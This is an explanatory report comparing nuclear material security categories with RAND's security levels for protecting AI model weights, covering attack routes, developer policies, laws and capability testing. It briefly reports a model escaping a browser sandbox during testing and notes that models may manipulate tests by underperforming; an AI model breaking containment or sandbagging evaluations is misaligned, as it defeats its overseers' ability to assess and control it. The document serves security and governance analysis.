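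Lackner also points out that Revision 5 refers to cyber attacks only in paragraphs 4.10 and 5.19, although an intruder who can switch off the alarms or add a name to the access list could get past several of the barriers described above. Experts began work on a new revision in early 2025. The project proposal, IAEA (2024), describes limited changes, mostly to inconsistencies and terminology, so the categories and their limits will probably stay the same.

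### Why sabotage has a separate scale

A material's category reflects how useful it is for a bomb, whereas the damage from sabotage depends on how much radioactivity escapes and where it goes. Theft of fresh fuel made of highly enriched uranium is a serious concern, and the fuel belongs in Category I if it contains more than 5 kg of uranium-235. But it is only weakly radioactive, so blowing it up would cause little contamination. After use in a reactor, the same fuel is much harder to steal, but blowing it up would cause far more contamination.

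Whole sites can differ in the same way. A factory that makes highly enriched fuel needs Category I protection, but an explosion there would do limited radiological harm. A power reactor that has just received its first low-enriched fuel has only Category III material. Once the reactor has run for a while, its spent fuel raises the site to Category II, still one level below the factory. An attack on its cooling could then melt the core and force the evacuation of a region, but the theft categories don't take this into account.

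A table of kilograms would not work for sabotage either, because the target may contain no nuclear material. Pumps, diesel generators and electrical switchgear keep a reactor core cool, and destroying them can release more radioactivity than a bomb in the fuel store. The severity of the release depends on the plant's design and surroundings. The IAEA guide therefore has no simple classification of sabotage targets and leaves each state to set its own thresholds.

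In this analysis, the operator assumes that the sabotage succeeds and calculates how much radioactivity could escape, ignoring guards, barriers and any measures to limit the damage. The operator then compares the result with two thresholds. The lower threshold marks unacceptable radiological consequences. A state may define it as a certain release of radioactivity, a dose to a person at a given place, or an event such as serious damage to a reactor core. The higher threshold marks high radiological consequences.

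If the worst case stays below the lower threshold, the operator must still secure safety equipment and control access to it. Above that threshold, the operator must identify the equipment and material that a saboteur could use to cause such a release, and protect them in proportion to the harm. Above the higher threshold, the operator designates vital areas, such as a control room or the rooms that house emergency cooling, and protects them about as strongly as an inner area. Nuclear power plants are usually in this top group.

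A site with both kinds of target must meet both sets of requirements, although one fence and one guard force can often serve both. The guards' response may differ, because they can still stop thieves at the gate on the way out, but saboteurs will have done their damage once they reach the pumps.

Neither scale deals with someone who steals radioactive material in order to scatter it. The cobalt-60 source in the truck hijacked in Mexico, for instance, is not in the category table. The IAEA ranks such sources separately, from 1 (most dangerous) to 5, by how badly they could injure people if not kept under control. Some objects need both rankings. ONR gives the example of a plutonium source, which may hold too little plutonium to reach Category III but could still harm anyone who handles it. The operator must then provide whichever protection is stricter.

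## RAND's five security levels for model weights

RAND defines each of its five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker that the protection should defeat, from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). A nuclear operator instead determines the required protection from the category of the material.

### How RAND built the scale

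Public evidence about stolen weights is scarce, so RAND relied mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them in senior security posts, and another four had previously worked at such companies. The rest were government security specialists, people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. More than half of the experts therefore came from the companies that would have to apply the measures, so they knew the systems best but also had the most to lose from expensive rules. RAND also reviewed academic papers, official documents, press reports and security firms' reports.

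With their help RAND drew up a list of 38 ways to get at weights. A method made the list if it had worked in a real attack on some digital system, or if several experts testified to secret cases. For newer methods, it was enough that most of the experts who commented thought success likely. The list has nine groups:

- running unauthorised code
- misusing credentials
- defeating the access control system
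- bypassing the main security system altogether
- exploiting weaknesses particular to AI
- reaching isolated data or networks
- entering premises
- compromising suppliers
- recruiting or coercing people

Extra defenses against one group of attacks do not make up for weak defenses against another. For example, excellent software security will not protect a developer's model weights if an employee accepts a bribe to steal them.

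The experts then scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5, and some of them debated the scores at workshops. The scores are rough, since most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND describes the final scores as a centre of opinion rather than an average. RAND placed each security measure at the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 for the method it defends against, then adjusted the lists with the experts to add overlapping defences. Eight of the 38 methods are feasible only for the top two classes of attacker, so a company used to defending against ordinary criminals may never have prepared for them.

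The scores for those top classes are also the least certain. Experts agreed far more about amateurs and criminals than about states, and many of the national security experts said that most major state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that its assessment may well understate the threat.

The levels cover only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. They don't cover tampering with a model (integrity), keeping it running (availability), misuse by ordinary customers, or openly released models. They also exclude training data, source code and the model's design. Weights are easier to protect than these, because an engineer can remember a model's design but not a terabyte of numbers. RAND mostly assumes that state attackers are foreign, and warns that developers have a much harder task in countries whose intelligence services have a history of domestic cyber or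 physical operations.

### From SL1 to SL5

Like the nuclear categories, the levels are cumulative. Each level has a definition that names the attacker and a benchmark that lists the measures RAND considers the minimum for stopping that attacker.

SL1 should stop amateurs and hackers who try the same attack on many targets, but it is not enough against more capable attackers. The developer limits and records access to the weights, requires two-factor authentication, and uses ordinary firewalls and antivirus software. It also trains new employees and reviews its own security at least once a year. Much of this comes with any modern cloud service.

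At SL2 the opponents are professionals with no special interest in the developer, such as criminal groups looking for easy victims. The weights stay encrypted on servers, never on laptops. The developer logs every direct access and watches its network for unauthorised copies, although researchers may still make copies that follow the rules. An accredited outside organisation must test the system before anyone treats it as secure. SL2 does not protect against dishonest employees, who are one of the biggest risks at this level.

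SL3 should stop criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and the developer's own disgruntled staff. RAND groups them because robust defence against any of them takes a similar investment. The developer keeps a few copies in central locations, and researchers can no longer make their own. People who work on the weights cannot read the file directly, but RAND suggests several ways to use it. They can call functions that the security team has checked, such as one that accepts text and returns the model's answer. They can run any code on a machine that lets out very little data. Or they can work freely on an isolated computer in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. No more than 50 people should have access to such a room, and no more than 20 should be able to copy the weights.

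The limit on outgoing data works because the weight file is so large. In one of RAND's examples, each researcher may take out 1 GB a month. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 GB, and a less precise version a quarter of that size could still perform decently. A single researcher would need almost 17 years to take out the smaller version. Fifty researchers acting together would need only about four months, so the number of accounts needs a limit as well. If much smaller models become dangerous, the limit on outgoing data may stop working.

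SL3 also requires two people to approve any change to sensitive code, and extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights. Outside testers receive an employee's login details to find out how much damage a dishonest employee could do. Researchers would have to replace or adapt many popular tools for debugging models or studying their inner workings, because those tools need full access to the weights.

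SL4 should withstand most standard operations by the leading state hackers, the kind that top countries can carry out more than 100 times a year. From this level on, RAND does not rely on software alone for the most critical protections. The weights are kept on a physically separate system, which may be one server or a whole data centre. Its outgoing connections are too slow to carry more than a small part of the weights in a year, for example 5%. Nobody may bring a phone or laptop near it. Where the technology is available, the developer uses confidential computing, in which a sealed part of the chip decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases only the answers, so that someone who controls the rest of the computer still cannot read the weights. The security team can veto product decisions, and the company vets its investors.

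SL5 is meant to defend against the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. RAND defines it more cautiously than the other levels, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to defeat most such operations. Training and much of the research move to a completely isolated network. RAND proposes serving customers through sealed hardware modules that would hold the weights and run the model but never release the weights. Companies already use similar modules for encryption keys, but RAND knew of none built for AI models. Armed guards protect the area, and nobody works there alone. Staff may not break the security rules even to repair a service that is down.

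At most 50 GB a month may leave the isolated network, and several people must approve each transfer. This limit is high for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, whose smaller version could leave in about four months. Security therefore depends heavily on the people who approve the transfers.

Some measures become stricter from level to level:

| Measure | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
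| Independent layers of defence | No figure | No figure | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Security team | May be one person | Qualified team on call at all hours | At least 24 people, or 5% of staff if that is more | About 100 people | No new figure |
| Team members with experience of state-level hackers | No figure | No figure | At least 1 | At least 10 | No new figure |

A layer counts as independent if the developer believes it would hold even if all the others failed. The number of layers rises because states may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found, and each could defeat a layer.

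In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It did not believe standard products and practices could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Several measures on the SL5 list still needed development, and developers would probably need help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed, especially about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest attackers. RAND offers its lists as a starting point and calls them "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

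### Which model needs which level

The IAEA's table places 4 kg of unirradiated plutonium in Category I, which determines the measures recommended to protect it. RAND's scale does not assign AI models to security levels in this way. A developer can use it to learn what it would probably take to stop a criminal syndicate, but not whether a particular model needs that much protection. RAND considered the assessment of large-scale risks from models too young a field to build on. Developers have tried to match models to levels of protection using the capability thresholds in their own policies.

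The labels also differ in meaning, because "Category I" describes the material and "SL3" describes the protection. A badly guarded store of plutonium is still Category I. A developer that claims SL3 is predicting that criminals and insiders would probably fail to steal its weights. It could implement every measure in the benchmark and still lose the weights to a criminal group, or it could keep the group out with different measures. It therefore matters whether a company that claims SL3 has checked its measures against the benchmark or tested whether its security would stop these attackers.

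### A draft standard for SL5

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security engineers from leading AI companies, produced a preliminary draft of requirements for the top level, SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) builds on NIST SP 800-53, an American catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use. It repeats the text of existing controls and adds what SL5 requires. For example, the catalogue lets an organisation decide which commands need two people's approval. The draft emphasises operations that involve protected models or their encryption keys, and requires at least one of the two people approving an operation on the weights to have the highest level of vetting.

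The draft covers more than RAND's levels do, adding integrity and availability, as well as research and software that would help a rival build a similar model. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer close to automating AI research. Such a company would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, which makes isolation easier to accept.

The network has no connection to the outside world. Systems can work directly on the weights only inside "weight enclaves" within this network. Each enclave stays within one building and runs only tested and signed code. A physical limit on bandwidth should keep the weights in even if other defences fail. Transfers too large for this limit have to travel on encrypted storage devices, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Experiments that AI models write and run take place in confined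 environments elsewhere in the network.

This first version focuses on measures that a developer can't add quickly. The rooms follow American rules for facilities that hold secret intelligence, with unbroken walls, floors and ceilings and shielding against stray radio signals. Builders should include these features from the start because they are hard to add to a finished data centre. The chips also need new features so that they decrypt data only inside the chip, block access from the host computer and resist tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's main processor for some of this, and the security of commercial chips does not protect against physical attacks. New chip features take years to develop, so a developer has to approach the manufacturer before the design is final.

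The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to do so. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help. They also don't know whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state attacker, even with several encryption devices in series.

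### Why ideas are harder to contain

An isolated enclave does little to protect a secret short enough to state in a sentence. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's scale to such secrets in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, defining them as the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They consulted 20 experts, ten of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and identified 44 attack routes.

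Insights are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Workshop participants said that some of the most important ones could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They rated routes that exploit people and careless procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Limits on outgoing data do little to protect insights, because a few lines of code would fit within any practical quota.

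Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once. A thief who steals an insight still needs chips, data and engineers to use it, but can apply it to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve the model. Someone who had stolen this method before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have made each of their own models much more useful.

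The new scale has five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same classes of attacker. Its main principle is compartmentalisation, meaning that each person learns only what their work requires. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of secrets and a programme against insider threats. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a developer at ISL4 or ISL5 may have to restrict remote work, travel and communication. These restrictions would probably disrupt research more than guarding weights does, because researchers make progress by talking to each other.

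A developer adds these measures to those that protect the weights, which can themselves reveal some of the techniques used to produce them. It can choose different levels for weights and insights, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let the developer decide which insights to protect.

### Where developers stand

Public estimates of developers' current levels are informal. In a May talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might have begun work on SL4, and that some were far behind. She presented this as her own judgement and noted that nobody states the levels publicly.

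*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a forum post from 2025, compares the companies' statements. Its author guesses that OpenAI was slightly above SL2, and believes Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2. xAI had claimed enough security to stop "a motivated non-state actor", which the author finds very implausible. There was little evidence for these judgements, because OpenAI had published nothing substantive about its security, and Google DeepMind and xAI had not justified their claims.

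*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, gives a more favourable estimate, placing leading developers broadly at SL3. It also describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which unauthorised people reached the company's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. The breach suggests a weakness in Anthropic's control of outside suppliers, and SL3 requires suppliers with access to sensitive material to be as secure as the developer. However, the breach doesn't show that Anthropic's weights were below SL3, because using a model is different from copying its weights.

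Together, the estimates suggest progress from SL2 to SL3 in about a year. But different people made them without a common test, so the progress may be smaller than it looks. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts what AI security needed most. Protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh in importance. Confidential computing ranked fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth, so important parts of SL4 and SL5 still needed work. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, and they disclose that the company could profit from the recommendations.

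### What SL5 would cost

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, first author on RAND's 2024 report, argues that no existing facility can both make full use of the leading models and protect them from the most capable states. He expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars. He doubts that companies will solve the problem alone, because a company bears only part of the harm from a breach and falls behind if it invests heavily in security while its rivals do not. He proposes government-owned facilities, beginning with small pilots that can run models but not train them.

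Security on this scale could also slow research. Thiergart concedes that government clearances take too long for the AI industry and that strict compartmentalisation would reduce productivity too much. Many of the technical staff are not American citizens, and few engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert. She would replace clearances with new forms of vetting, open to foreign staff, and use other safeguards to offset the remaining risk. The draft standard would let engineers work from an office in a city such as San Francisco, but the office would need the same protection as the data centre and a secure link to it.

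The main reply to both objections is to prepare for SL5 without putting it into use yet. Nevo argues that developing the tools does not in itself slow down AI, and that governments and companies can decide later when to use them. This answers the worry about productivity better than the one about cost, because somebody has to pay for the buildings and chips even if no model ever needs them. It also depends on seeing the need early, because if SL5 requires six months' notice, a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model would have to rely on weaker protection in the meantime.

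Some of the experts RAND consulted would object to the spending for more basic reasons. If the SL3 measures stop everyone, further spending adds no protection, but that premise is hard to reconcile with the eight attack methods that only states are likely to manage. If nothing can stop the strongest states, SL5 might also seem pointless. Thiergart replies that developers can at least make an attack much more expensive. That matters even to a rich state, because it can give top priority to only a few operations at a time.

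## How a model is assigned to a security level

Developers assign a model to a security level by giving it tasks, judging from the results whether it has reached a capability threshold, and applying the protection that their policy attaches to that threshold. They rely on judgment because no instrument measures how dangerous a stolen model would be. By contrast, an operator can find the category of a store of plutonium by weighing it and measuring its isotopes. Each developer writes its own policy, so the thresholds and the protection differ between companies.

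### From a test result to a decision

Suppose a developer worries that its model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. It can't test this directly, so it uses substitutes, such as questions about laboratory procedures, planning tasks that experts grade, or trials in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work with the model's help. Staff then judge whether the results put the model over the threshold in the developer's policy. If they do, the developer checks whether its defences meet the security standard the policy requires for that threshold. Finally, someone decides whether the developer may continue training the model, use it internally or release it.

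The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set out these stages in order, from a preliminary assessment to separate decisions on the model's capability and on the safeguards. Since October 2024, Anthropic had required a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold, so unclear results counted in favour of stronger protection.

Because a thief can remove a model's refusals, testers who want to set a security level should use a version without them and try as hard as a determined thief would to elicit its dangerous capabilities. A high refusal rate suggests that customers will have difficulty misusing the model, but it doesn't show what a thief could do with stolen weights.

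### Anthropic

Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 includes a Security Standard for the weights, aimed mainly at non-state attackers. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company prepared ASL-3 while its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet require it. Anthropic first applied the standard in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that Opus 4 was over the threshold for help with biological weapons, but could no longer rule this out.

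Under a non-binding plan that Anthropic published in October 2024, for example, nobody would have permanent, far-reaching access to the weights. To get temporary access, an employee would have to give a reason, use a hardware key and get a colleague's approval. Researchers would work with tools that do not touch the weights file directly. The company would also plant fake weights on its systems, because anyone who opens them is probably an intruder.

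Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped the company's earlier promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic (2026) explains that test results were too ambiguous to persuade others, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. As an example, it cites RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to reach, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

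Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, ASL-3 remains the minimum for models that could help people with basic technical training produce known types of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic will maintain or improve these protections whatever its competitors do.

For more dangerous models, the policy separates Anthropic's plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the few experts able to design new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that automate AI research, because automated research could bring about the other dangers very quickly. Anthropic's own plan is less specific. To address the weapons risk, the company will extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. For automated research, it will pay for ambitious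 security projects and keep detailed logs of its AI development.

Crossing the highest threshold therefore doesn't oblige Anthropic to reach SL4. This became a practical matter on 10 November 2026, when the company declared in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold for automated research, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

The policy requires Anthropic to delay if it has such a model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay ends when Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and a separate trust must also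 approve.

Critics see the new version as a retreat. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a list by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, which includes the charge that Anthropic has abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Anthropic replies that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace. That is a reasonable argument against stopping work, but a weaker one against a firm commitment on weight security. A developer may fall behind somewhat if it pays for SL4, but it would lose its lead to anyone who stole its weights.

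### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. The April 2025 version requires a security standard for High models that includes layered defences, restricted access, encryption and outside audits, but it does not refer to RAND's levels. It has no security standard for Critical models, so OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified one. The company's leadership makes these decisions with advice from the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of employees.

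Astra was the first model to reach Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the assessment as preliminary and notes that OpenAI had taken the same approach to biology in 2025.

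More evidence followed within weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra did much better than its predecessor on this test too, and found and used two unreported flaws while taking it. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer running it. OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later.

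OpenAI has published less about how it protected the weights, but the reported measures would make them harder to steal. It paused some training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, isolated its training systems more strictly and held back its large training run until 28 August. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) also mentions encryption of checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a developer saves during training.

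OpenAI's *Path to Astra* discusses only two ways Astra could cause severe harm: customers could misuse it, or it could act without permission. The paper doesn't discuss theft or specify which attackers the weights should be protected from. A thief would get Astra's hacking ability without any of the monitoring that OpenAI relies on for its release.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework most resembles the nuclear table, because it gives a RAND level for each of several thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. The September 2025 version recommends SL2 for models that could significantly help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. DeepMind argues that such security is worth much less if other developers do not adopt it.

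Meta's February 2025 framework limits access to High and Critical models to a small group and calls for protection against theft, but does not specify a security level. Meta would also stop developing Critical models. xAI's 2025 framework contains the claim about "a motivated non-state actor" and does not raise the security level as models become more capable.

| Developer and version | Trigger | Security for the weights | Who decides |
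|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Help with known chemical or biological weapons | At least ASL-3 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Help with new chemical or biological weapons | At least ASL-3; about SL4 recommended for the industry | The same |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Automated AI research | Security research projects; about SL4 recommended for the industry | The same |
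| OpenAI, April 2025 | High | OpenAI's own High standard | Leadership, on advice from the Safety Advisory Group |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical | No standard; development halts until there is one | The same |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Help with biological weapons or cyberattacks | SL2 recommended | Internal governance bodies |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Acceleration of AI research | SL3 recommended | The same |
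| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Automation of AI research | SL4 recommended | The same |
| Meta, February 2025 | High or Critical | Access for a small group, protection against theft | Company leadership |
| xAI, 2025 | None | Enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker | The company |

Anthropic and DeepMind both recommend about SL4 for automated research, but they differ more on biology. DeepMind recommends SL2, which is not meant to stop dishonest employees or criminals who target the company specifically. Anthropic's ASL-3 is meant to stop a wider range of attackers. Two developers could therefore protect models of similar ability in biology against different attackers, whereas countries that use the IAEA table put the same amount of plutonium in the same category.

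### What the law requires

European law requires developers, in general terms, to secure their model weights, while the American state laws require them to publish a security policy and follow it.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it doesn't define "adequate". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

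A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to comply. A developer that signs it must set a Security Goal specifying which attackers its measures should withstand. The goal must cover insiders and outside attackers without state backing, and must take account of what the developer's models can do now and will probably be able to do soon. An appendix lists measures such as a register of all devices that store the weights. A draft from March 2025 set SL3 as the minimum, but the final text specifies no RAND level, so signatories decide how far to go beyond protecting against insiders and non-state attackers. The duty does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are public.

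OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed the chapter that contains these rules. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. They must also follow it, so a developer that promises SL3 breaks the law if it falls short, although it could legally have promised a lower level.

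This gives developers a reason to promise little in the documents they write for regulators. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for such laws. According to Calvin's list, that framework is weaker than the company's main policy and includes no binding commitments about the use of models inside the company.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows SB 53 and sets no security level either.

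The American defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Department of Defense to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering theft among other risks, and to put the requirements into its contracts. Contractors would then have to meet a certain standard of protection, much as buyers of Australian uranium must apply the measures in INFCIRC/225 as a condition of supply. The requirements would apply only to companies that sell to the military.

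### How tests can misplace a model

A test may underestimate what a model can do, because it measures only what the testers got out of it. In its review of the first year of its policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques. Testers had not always let the model reason step by step, or make several attempts and keep the best. Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had led to a serious underestimate. But someone who steals the weights has no deadline and may find a method that the testers missed.

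The tests for some dangers have become too easy. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low. Passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high either, because someone who can answer questions about a procedure may still fail to carry it out in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but it calls the results ambiguous and says that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

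Unlike plutonium being weighed, a model may also affect its own test result. Anthropic's policy accounts for the possibility that models will increasingly detect and manipulate testing, for instance by performing worse than they could.

Assigning a model to a security level can take considerable judgement, as the dispute over Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows. One way to meet the threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of AI's own contribution to research. In Anthropic's example, if progress normally produces a ninefold gain in a year, doubling its speed would produce an 81-fold gain, which would normally take two years. The company has to estimate the normal rate and how much of the increase comes from AI. It revised the definition in April and July 2026, and concedes that it has "proven difficult to operationalize".

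In August 2026 Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in a private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers concerned, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

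In a separate investigation, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, gives the margin of error as 1.5 to 2.8, a range that extends well above and below the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded from the investigation that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

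On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but that this was uncertain. In a filing the next day, it declared the threshold met based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. Both statements can be true, but outsiders cannot check the second because Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind it.

A decent scale can distinguish 1.97 kg of plutonium from 2 kg, the threshold for Category I. Assessments of AI models are too imprecise to detect a difference that small. For nuclear material, experts made the hard judgement once, for everyone, when they chose the limits in the table. AI developers have to make a hard judgement about every new model, and they have a financial interest in the answer.

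### Assigning a level before the weights exist

The operator of a plant that separates plutonium knows before the plant opens that it will hold Category I material, and builds the strong room first. A developer that waits for test results before assigning a security level already has the weights it may need to protect. When OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical, the weights already existed, and some of the stronger controls came afterwards. If a thief had copied an earlier checkpoint, later controls would not have recovered it. To avoid this gap, a developer needs a way to choose the level before or during training.

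One candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into a model. For a typical language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of text fragments in training. The program performs about two operations per parameter to make each prediction and about four more to work out the adjustments. For Llama 3.1 405B, which saw 15.6 trillion fragments, the result is:

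6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

Training compute is the closest equivalent to the weight in kilograms used to classify nuclear material. The developer knows it in advance from the size of the planned run, and a regulator could check it against records of chips and electricity. It doesn't depend on how the model behaves in tests or on testers agreeing about what counts as dangerous. A developer's wish to stay below the limit doesn't change the measurement either, provided that all stages of training count.

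Compute measures what went into a model, but the link between that and the model's abilities keeps changing. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. After two years, developers would need only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations for an ability that used to take 10²⁶, and a fixed limit of 10²⁶ would miss the new model. According to The Indian Express, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A limit based on compute alone would not have detected that acceleration.

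Training compute also doesn't indicate which dangers a model poses. A smaller model that specialises in biology may help a bioterrorist more than a large one trained without biological data. Distillation from a large model can make a small one more capable than the compute used to train it would suggest.

Because of these faults, compute should not be the sole basis for a security level, but a developer can still use it to set a provisional one. The developer would protect any training run above a certain size at the higher level from the start, and lower the protection only if tests showed that the model did not need it. The AI Act works a little like this, since a provider can argue that a model above 10²⁵ operations does not belong in the strictest group. Anthropic's policy from October 2024 decided when to test partly by "effective compute", a related measure that also counts gains from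 better methods. It required a new full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of improvements to a finished model.

The compute limit would need regular revision, and small specialised models would need a separate rule. A committee would have to revise the limit and write the rule, so using compute would remove less judgement than intended.

Alternatively, a developer that can't rule out a dangerous ability can assign the higher level as a precaution, as Anthropic did with Opus 4 and OpenAI with Astra. Unnecessary protection wastes money and slows research, but the developer can relax it later, whereas too little protection may lead to a theft that nobody can undo.

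Apart from the expense, the main drawback of assigning levels as a precaution is that if every new model is placed at ASL-3 because nobody can rule out the danger, the level no longer shows which models are dangerous. Anthropic found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to act. This is a fair objection to using security levels as evidence of danger, but their main purpose is to prevent theft of the weights.

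As a precaution, Anthropic decided in November 2026 to postpone the first stage of training its next model from November to January, so that it could strengthen its alignment work and the protection of its weights. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

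Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments before training or internal use. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that under his proposal, regulators could block the training of models that exceed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. This would resemble a nuclear licence, which an operator needs before the material arrives. Because the model wouldn't exist yet, the regulator would have to judge it from its planned compute and its predecessors' abilities.

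A developer can assign a model to a higher level as a precaution only if it can already provide that level of protection. Anthropic could move Opus 4 to ASL-3 early because it had spent months preparing the measures. A developer that suspects its next model will need SL5 cannot do this yet, so it can either wait or train the model under weaker protection.

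## Attractiveness of nuclear material and of model weights

The IAEA table puts 4 kg of unirradiated plutonium in Category I whether it is solid metal or dissolved in a large tank of acid. A thief could carry the metal away in a bag. The tank might weigh several tonnes, and someone would have to extract the plutonium before it could be used in a bomb. A table based only on quantity and isotope therefore overrates some material. To correct this, the United States also grades its government stocks by form.

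### The Department of Energy's table

The US Department of Energy, which oversees the American nuclear weapons laboratories, sets out its current rules in *Safeguards and Security Program*, an order approved in August 2026. The order gives sites more freedom in how they protect their material, but it keeps the table from the previous order, 474.2A. The table has five attractiveness levels, from A for complete weapons to E for material that is very hard to use. The level and quantity of a material together determine its category. The department also has a Category IV, below the IAEA's three.

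These are the limits for plutonium and uranium-233:

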